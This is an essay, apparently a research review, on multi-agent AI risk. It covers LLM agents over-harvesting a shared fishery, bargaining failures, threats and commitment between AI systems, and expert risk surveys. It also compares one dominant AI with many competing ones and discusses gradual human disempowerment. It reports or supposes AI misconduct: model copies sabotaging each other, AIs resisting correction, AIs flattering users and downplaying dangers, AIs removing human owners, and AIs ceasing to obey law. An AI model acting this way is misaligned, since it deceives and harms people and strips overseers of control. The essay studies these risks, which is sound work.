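Microsoft Research planted every attack in its tests, so they show how a network amplifies malice but not whether it would do harm without any. An older experiment, *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024), had no attacker. It put five language-model agents in charge of a lake with 100 tonnes of fish. Each month, the fish left after the catch doubled, up to 100 tonnes. The agents could take ten tonnes each per month indefinitely, but if each took twelve, the lake would be empty in the third month. Across this test and two similar ones, about a shared pasture and pollution,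 even the best model's groups kept the resource from collapsing in fewer than 54% of runs. The models dated from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, sorts these failures by the systems' goals. *Miscoordination* happens when systems with the same goal fail to achieve it together. Two self-driving cars trying to avoid a collision may still crash if one has learned to swerve left and the other to swerve right. *Conflict* happens when systems with different goals fail to reach a deal that would have been better for all of them. *Collusion* happens when systems cooperate in ways people don't want.

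The division is useful because the three failures need different remedies, and a remedy for one can make another worse. A private channel would let the two cars agree on who goes which way, but it would also help two sellers agree on a price. The lake example falls between the categories, since every agent wants the fish to last but also wants a larger share. Many cascades don't fit the categories well either. The traders of 2010, for example, were neither trying to cooperate nor bargaining. The report treats unstable dynamics separately, as one of several risk factors that can lead to any of the three failures.

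### Why both sides may fight when both would lose

Fighting destroys things, so there should always be a peaceful deal that leaves both sides better off than fighting would. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Jesse Clifton, 2020) asks why AI systems might fail to find such a deal. It draws on research about human wars, especially political scientist James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995).

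Suppose systems A and B are competing for a block of computing power worth 100, and each would lose 20 by fighting over it, win or lose. If each has an even chance of winning, fighting leaves each with 30 on average, so both would do better with any split that gives each more than 30.

Private information can prevent this deal. A might know a secret way into B's computers that raises its chance of winning to 80%. It would then expect 60 from a fight and refuse anything less. B can't tell whether A has this advantage, but thinks there is a 30% chance. If B offers 60, A accepts either way and B keeps 40. If B offers 30, a weak A, without the advantage, accepts and B keeps 70, but a strong A fights and B can expect nothing. The low offer is worth 49 to B on average, which is more than 40, so B makes it and accepts a 30% risk of a fight. A can't avoid this by claiming to be strong, because a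 weak A would claim the same. It could prove its strength by revealing the way in, but then B would close it.

Even without secrets, a deal may fail because neither side can trust the other's promises. Suppose A and B are competing for computing power worth 100 a year for ten years. The winner of a fight keeps all of it, but each side loses 20 by fighting. They are equally strong today, but by next year A will have a 90% chance of winning. If B fights now, it expects 480. An even split for ten years would give each of them 500, but A will have no reason to honour it once it is stronger. From next year, B could count on only about 70 in total, the amount it would expect from fighting then. Even if A offered B all of this year's computing power, B would expect only about 170 overall, so it would do better to attack immediately. This problem may be worse for AI than for states, because an AI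 system's abilities can double within months.

Threats are a third way conflict can start. Suppose system A can destroy data worth 50 to system B, losing 5 itself, and demands 20 not to do it. If A always carries out its threats, it gains on average from making them as long as B gives in more than a fifth of the time. B might discourage threats by committing never to pay. But if A commits to carrying out its threat and B commits to refusing, each before learning of the other's commitment, A destroys the data and together they lose 55.

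### Why loyalty to an owner does not prevent conflict

All of these fights can happen between obedient AIs. A and B could each be perfectly aligned with its owner and still fight, just as two honest lawyers can lead their clients into a ruinous lawsuit. If the owners want the same computing power, their agents will compete for it, and a more loyal agent may bargain harder.

An owner can gain by making an agent stubborn. An agent that can't accept less than 60 out of 100 will get 60 from an opponent that prefers 40 to a fight. But if both owners do this, the demands add up to 120, so the agents fight and each side can expect only 30. People make the same mistake, but they can usually reconsider. Kennedy and Khrushchev had 13 days to resolve the Cuban missile crisis, whereas two agents might go from a demand to an attack in seconds.

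AIs that gave weight to everyone's interests would have less to fight over. But companies and armies will mostly want agents that serve their own side.

### Whether AIs could make better promises

AIs may be better than people at proving what they will do, because one program can read another's code, while a person's intentions are hidden. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) showed that a program can safely cooperate, even where each side would normally gain by betraying the other, if it cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Any program written to betray it would have different code.

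DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) extend this idea to secrets in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*. They prove that, under certain conditions, agents can avoid wasteful outcomes if they can make both their promises and their disclosures depend on the other side's commitments. In the example above, A would reveal its way into B's computers only after B had verifiably committed not to close it until they had made a deal. B would then see that A was strong and offer 60, so they would not fight.

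Real systems may not be able to do this. A modern AI model consists of billions of numbers, and nobody can tell from them whether it will keep a promise. Even if B could, it would need to know that the model it had inspected was the one making the decisions, and that A's owner wouldn't later replace it. Showing B the model would also let B copy it or look for weaknesses. And any method that made A's promises more believable would do the same for its threats, because A could also use it to commit to an attack.

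Systems might also bind themselves to threats, or attack a rising rival, before they have reliable ways to verify anything. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni add in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (2022) that some systems might want to harm a rival for its own sake, in which case no promise would help. The reply therefore works best for deals that a third program can enforce, such as a payment held until both sides have delivered, and worst for the most important cases, which are hidden weapons and shifts in power.

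### How experts rank these risks

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts in three rounds between September and November 2025. After each round, the experts saw one another's answers and could change their own. They rated 24 kinds of risk over a five-year horizon, including "multi-agent risks", which include conflict, collusion, cascading failures and selection pressures.

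Experts did not rate multi-agent risks among the five most severe of the 24 risks, or most often choose them among their top five concerns. But they gave each of the 24 at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, even if companies and governments took practical precautions.

The lower ranking may partly reflect how the survey divided up the risks. A cyberattack by a group of agents could count as a cyberattack rather than a multi-agent risk, and one expert described multi-agent systems more as a catalyst for other dangers than as a separate danger. The survey also took place before hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Another participant already worried less about the first AGI suddenly taking off than about many systems working together too fast for people to intervene.

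The experts did not clearly favour either side of the dispute over one AI or many. They rated the severity of competition between developers at 3.49 out of 5 and that of concentration of power at 3.47. They put the chance of a catastrophe at 17% for competition and 18% for concentration, with wide and overlapping margins of error. Saeri and colleagues caution that experts like these often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do, so the comparison between risks is probably more reliable than the percentages.

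### What a single system avoids

A single dominant system would end bargaining failures between rival AIs, because it could impose a settlement. It could also make every self-driving car swerve the same way. But these benefits begin only once the system is dominant. While it is rising, its rivals, like B, have good reason to attack before it is too late.

Conflict could also reappear within the system, because its agents would have different tasks and information. Anthropic found that even copies of one model sabotaged one another when their instructions clashed. A single owner can fix this more easily than two rival companies can, by changing the instructions or making the agents share information.

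Cascades are harder to avoid, because May's formula doesn't depend on who owns the members. A thousand agents inside one system are as unstable as a thousand separate ones with the same links, and more unstable if they all react alike. In October 2021, Facebook suffered a cascade within its own network. According to the company's account, *More details about the October 4 outage* (2021), a routine maintenance command accidentally disconnected its data centres from one another, and a bug kept a checking tool from blocking the command. The servers that tell other computers where to find Facebook then withdrew from the internet, as they were designed to do when they lost contact with the data centres. The failure also disabled many of the tools that engineers needed to repair it. Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp were down for about six hours.

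During those hours, people could switch to rival messaging services, and Telegram reported 70 million new users in a single day. Users of a single dominant system would have no alternative, but its owner could limit the damage by dividing the system into compartments. If 1,000 agents worked in ten separate groups of 100, with 10% of the pairs in each group linked, May's number would fall from 2 to 0.63. However, a useful discovery in one group would no longer reach the others automatically.

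## Human influence under one dominant AI and under many competing ones

People could lose control of their future if AI systems came to make the decisions that matter, even without any attack or blackout. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way of getting it back. Disempowered people might still be numerous and rich. One dominant AI and many competing ones threaten human influence in different ways and leave people different chances of recovering it.

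### One system in charge

Suppose a single AI runs every hospital in the world and aims to make people live as long as possible. It keeps terminally ill patients on life support against their wishes and overrules doctors who object. If twenty systems ran the hospitals and only one had this aim, its patients could see that people elsewhere were dying more peacefully, and demand the same. With only one system, people would have no such comparison, and a system powerful enough to have no rivals may also be able to resist correction.

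A dominant AI could also faithfully obey the wrong people. Tests for faulty aims wouldn't reveal this, because the AI would be working as intended. Dictators have always needed soldiers, police and clerks, who sometimes refuse orders or hold back. In October 1989, East German security forces in Leipzig let about 70,000 demonstrators march, and the country's leader resigned nine days later. An AI police force that always obeyed would remove this limit on a ruler's power. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* adds that people inside the controlling organisation would compete fiercely for command, and that the most ruthless would often win.

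Either kind of mistake could become permanent. Researchers use the term *value lock-in* for when one group's or one period's values can no longer change. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the example of AI systems trained in the 1960s, whose moral defects many people of the time wouldn't have noticed. In England, sex between men was a crime until 1967, and an AI that enforced the law of 1965 and blocked reform might still be enforcing it. Several of the best-known people who held Enlightenment values in the eighteenth century owned slaves, yet some people hope that the United States could use a lead in AI to lock in those values worldwide.

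A government with a 2% chance of losing power each year has an even chance of lasting 34 years. If AI cut the yearly chance of losing power to 0.1%, the government would have an even chance of lasting almost 700 years.

### What one system could prevent

One dominant system would be easier to test. If the world has 200 specialists who can find dangerous flaws in AI, all of them can work on the same system. With twenty rival systems, each gets ten specialists, and its owner may replace it before they have finished. A developer without rivals could also wait for the results.

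A single authority's largest advantage is in cases where one failure anywhere can harm everyone. It could stop every laboratory in the world from making a particular virus, whereas in a world of twenty powers, all twenty would have to enforce the ban. However, surveillance that can be used to find a secret laboratory can also be used to find a secret opposition meeting. It is hard to have the protection without the danger to political opposition, because both come largely from the same power.

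### How competition could push people aside

A world of many competing AIs might never have a single ruler. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could still lose control permanently, even if AI improves slowly and no AI seeks power.

Their argument begins with why institutions serve people at all. People can vote, strike and choose what to buy, and institutions have also been unable to function without them. Pay for labour has made up about 60% of US output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%, so companies have needed people as workers and customers. Governments have needed them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Even harmful ideologies had a limit, because one that destroyed its believers tended to disappear with them.

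AI could end governments' dependence on workers. Suppose a government gets 70% of its revenue from workers. If a third of them strike, it loses 23% of its revenue and has good reason to negotiate. If AI companies pay most of the tax and workers supply only 5%, the same strike costs the government less than 2%. The workers can still vote, but the government loses little by ignoring them between elections, or by making the elections less fair.

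Governments that get most of their money from oil already show part of this pattern. In Saudi Arabia and Oman, oil money pays for extensive public services, but citizens have little say in how they are governed. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), which proposes a tax on the use of AI, claims that most citizens of these two countries and Venezuela live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Norway remained a democracy after it found oil, which suggests that institutions can survive oil wealth if they are already strong. But Norwegians also kept working and paying taxes, so Norway doesn't show what happens when a state hardly needs its people's work or taxes.

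A remedy in one area can weaken people's position in another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people depend on a government that no longer depends on them. The companies can also use their profits to influence laws and public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades.

People might not feel any poorer at first. Suppose the economy grows tenfold while the share of income that people control falls from 100% to 20%. Their income doubles. But if people and AIs each spend a tenth of their income on land, and the amount of land stays the same, people can afford only a fifth of the land they used to have. Kulveit and colleagues call a loss of share *relative* disempowerment, and a struggle to meet even basic needs *absolute* disempowerment. Because growing food takes land, relative disempowerment could lead to absolute disempowerment.

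### A company that has to automate

Suppose two delivery companies each take in $100 million a year and spend $95 million, including $10 million on managers who set prices and plan routes. One company replaces its managers with an AI system that costs $1 million. Its costs fall to $86 million, so it can cut prices by 6%, carry the same number of parcels and still make more profit. If the other company matches those prices, it takes in $94 million but still spends $95 million, so it has to automate too.

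Competition may then lower prices until each company makes $5 million again. Customers pay 9% less, the owners are no better off, and no person sets prices or plans routes at either company. A government could require a manager to approve every decision, but a foreign company without that rule could then undercut both.

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, applied this reasoning to a whole economy in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In his story, companies that automate their management outcompete the rest. Automated companies in construction, materials and utilities trade mostly with one another, because waiting for people slows them down. They form a "production web" that can run without outside help. Countries with loose rules attract these companies and boom, so stricter countries relax their rules or fall behind. Goods are so cheap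 that it is hard to prove in court that the companies harm consumers. By the time people agree that the companies are dangerous, they depend on them too much to stop them. The companies eventually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

Critch tells several versions of the story. In one, managers lose their jobs first; in another, engineers do; and in a third, the banks automate instead of being left behind. All of them end the same way, because competition favours faster production regardless of who takes each step. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Correcting one AI or shutting down one company would therefore not be enough to change the outcome.

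The story is least convincing where the companies stop serving their owners. Shareholders need water too, so an AI that served them well would not destroy it unless each company gained more from its own pollution than its shareholders lost. Governments have sometimes solved problems of that kind, as in 1987, when they agreed to phase out chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer. Critch's ending therefore requires a much worse failure of regulation, or AIs whose aims differ from their owners'. He does assume that the aims differ, since the companies' real objectives come from training on business results and nobody fully understands them.

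### Wages at the price of a machine

If a machine can do a job for $2 an hour, few employers will pay a person much more than that. Bostrom extended this to nearly all work in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 17*, a reading-group guide to the book, he expects wages to fall to about the price of the machines that could replace people, which may be less than a person needs to live. This assumes cheap machines that arrive quickly, light regulation, and strong property rights. Owners of capital would then receive all the income. Bostrom compares workers to horses, whose number in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to about 2 million by the early 1950s.

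Competition could also reduce AIs themselves to subsistence. Copying a program is quick, so if every new copy can claim a share of common resources, copies will multiply until each has barely enough to run. Expanding into space would not help for long, because the volume within reach grows at most with the cube of time, while a population can keep doubling. According to the guide, a society could avoid this by requiring whoever creates a copy to provide for it from their own resources.

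The economist Tyler Cowen expects machines to keep complementing human work. A doctor might become more of a coach and motivator, and rich people would pay well for personal service. Such jobs could exist even if AIs were better at almost everything, since people still watch human chess players whom a phone app could beat. But these jobs require customers who prefer human service and can pay for it.

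### Owning, taxing and voting

The most detailed reply to Kulveit and colleagues, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts that wages may disappear but doubts that all people would lose power. Somebody has to own the machines, and by default people will. Competition rewards investors who let AIs manage their money without supervision, but it doesn't require them to give the AIs ownership of it. If AIs did earn wages, the copying that Bostrom describes could push those wages down to the cost of running the AIs, and governments could tax the wages at more than 50%.

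This is a good answer for humanity as a whole but not for someone who owns no shares. The essay itself predicts that power will become concentrated among a small number of people. Its guess is that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. By contrast, Kulveit and colleagues quote Critch's 2024 estimate of a 50% chance that people will gradually cede the Earth to AI in a way that leads to extinction. Both figures are personal judgments rather than results from a model that others could check.

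Ownership may also fail to preserve power. Kulveit and colleagues use Beren Millidge's example of English landowners, who began in a strong position but lost influence to industrial entrepreneurs. But many landowners stayed rich for generations, so people with capital might have a long time to respond.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also describes how even owners might give up control. In its scenario, around twenty leading companies sell AIs that flatter their users and play down long-term dangers. People who use these AIs come to think it is fine for an AI to spend resources on its own projects, and those who object deploy fewer AIs and so fall behind. The scenario requires AIs that are somewhat misaligned, but none of them has to plan a takeover.

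Voters could object before things went that far. A commenter on the *Gradual Disempowerment* post asks why politicians couldn't win elections by pointing out that people were starving while resources went to AI. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues more broadly that such scenarios include feedback that worsens the problem but none that slows it, and that they leave out organised resistance. The mere expectation of advanced AI might cause serious conflict before it arrives.

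*Memetic Capture* (2026) answers that people may not notice what they are losing, because culture shapes what they want. If AI gradually changes what they want, they may experience this as a change of mind and see nothing to resist. That could happen, but the claim is hard to test, because a contented population would be consistent with it whether or not AI had manipulated anyone.

People's resistance is also strongest while governments and companies still need them. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* therefore argues for introducing new taxes before governments lose their reason to adopt them. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests leaving much of the work until later, when people will understand the problem better and can use powerful AI to solve it. Waiting makes sense only if people's understanding improves faster than their bargaining power declines.

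Better advice might not be enough even then. In a discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one author describes several communities in an arms race, each with a loyal AI diplomat. The diplomats might end the race, or they might make commitments that prevent a settlement. The author is unsure which would happen and thinks it depends on whether such problems become easier or harder as everyone gets smarter.

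Voting would protect people less if AIs could vote too. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) considers digital minds that might have stronger moral claims to resources and influence than any human. If a country with 50 million voters gave the vote to 1,000 such minds, and their number doubled every month, they would outnumber the human voters within 16 months.

### Measuring a loss of influence

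Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of the economy separately from labour's and capital's, the fraction of major company decisions that AI makes, the share of popular culture it produces, and how complicated laws become. Each measure could mislead on its own. For example, if labour's share of income fell because pension funds owned more robots, ordinary people might have lost very little.

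*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for disempowerment in how people actually use language models. It argues that before people compete with independent AIs, they will compete with teams of people and AI assistants. For example, a journalist might let an assistant write articles that don't quite express her views, and produce five times as many as a colleague who writes alone. Her articles may crowd out his, although neither journalist wanted that. Studies like this can show whether AI is distorting individual decisions, but not whether governments have become less responsive to citizens.

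### Whether competing AIs would need human law

Another reply is that AIs that trade with one another will need contracts, courts and property rights, and may avoid robbing people because that would damage these institutions. Younger people could similarly take pensioners' savings by force but rarely try, partly because they rely on the same laws themselves.

But younger people also expect to grow old, and no AI expects to become human. AIs could also agree on laws that protect only those able to defend themselves. European colonists had strong property rights among themselves and still took land from the people already living there. If AIs outperformed people at nearly everything, including running courts, they would need law but not necessarily human law. In Wu's worst case, AIs stop obeying human law once they are powerful enough.

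The reply is stronger if people's rights are part of the system that AIs use from the beginning. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes that AI agents act through "A-corps", legal entities with human owners. The paper responds to the objection that this would speed up disempowerment by arguing that the profits from automation have to go somewhere, and that other forms of disempowerment need political remedies. With A-corps, an AI that wanted to remove its human owner would have to overturn ownership records that other AIs also relied on. This would discourage a single dishonest AI more than a group of AIs that could rewrite the records together.

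### Influence through coalitions

Philosophers Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein tentatively conclude that many superintelligent AIs would be safer than one. They imagine that each new AI has a 10% chance of sharing human values. A single dominant AI would then have a 10% chance of being safe, while about a tenth of the AIs in a large population would share those values.

Whether that tenth is enough depends on how many friendly AIs it takes to protect people. The table shows the chance that 20 AIs include enough friendly ones if each independently has a 10% chance of being friendly.

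| Friendly AIs needed | Chance that at least this many are friendly |
|---|---|
| 1 | 88% |
| 2 | 61% |
| 3 | 32% |
| 4 | 13% |
| 5 | 4% |

Twenty AIs are therefore safer than one if four friendly ones can protect people, but not if it takes five. Similar training would make the AIs more likely to be friendly or unfriendly together, which would bring the chance of safety back towards 10%. If alignment were easier and each AI had a 90% chance of being friendly, but a single unfriendly one could destroy everything, twenty AIs would have only a 12% chance of being safe, compared with 90% for one.

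Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein add that people might have influence even among mostly unfriendly AIs, as small states do in alliances. Suppose people hold 2% of all power and two rival AIs hold 49% each. Whichever AI people join has a majority, so both have a reason to offer them something. If three AIs instead hold just under 33% each, any two have a majority without people, so people have nothing to offer. A weak partner is decisive only when the strong ones are almost evenly matched, and its ally may break promises after winning.

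Small states can also offer things their allies can't produce for themselves. Iceland has no army, but NATO values its location. If AIs outperformed people at nearly everything, people would have little to offer except what they already owned or controlled, such as land and legal authority. The coalition argument therefore depends partly on AIs respecting human law. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also accept that people could become civilian casualties of a long war between AIs, and that a single dominant AI might be safer if such wars were likely.

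### Animals among competing humans

Humans already outperform other animals at almost everything that brings power, and rivalry between humans has seldom protected those animals. In the twentieth century, whaling nations competed for the same whales, and a crew that spared one often left it for another crew to kill. Many whale populations collapsed. Some recovered after rival countries cooperated to protect them by banning commercial whaling from the mid-1980s.

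Protection by a single ruler has worked too, though not reliably. Polish kings and later Russian tsars kept the Białowieża forest as a hunting ground, and several hundred European bison survived there. During the First World War and its aftermath, when nobody had firm control, soldiers and poachers killed all the wild ones. In exceptional cases rivalry has also helped, though unintentionally. Rare cranes spend the winter in the strip of land between North and South Korea because neither side can farm or build there.

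The way people treat animals also casts some doubt on the hope that a friendly minority would be enough. Surely more than a tenth of people care about animals, and campaigners have won some protections, such as the European Union's ban on the barest cages for hens. But farmers raise billions of chickens in conditions that many of these people dislike. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in an AI economy to cattle on an industrial farm, which have food and shelter but no influence over the system that provides them.

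The comparison is weaker as a prediction, because people now have advantages that animals never had. Whales didn't design the whalers, test them or decide how many to build, and they couldn't own the ships, go to court or explain what they wanted. People can do all of these things with AI. They can also train AIs to care about them, whereas human concern for animals developed without the animals' help. But if competition leads people to give up these advantages one at a time, their position will become more like that of the whales.
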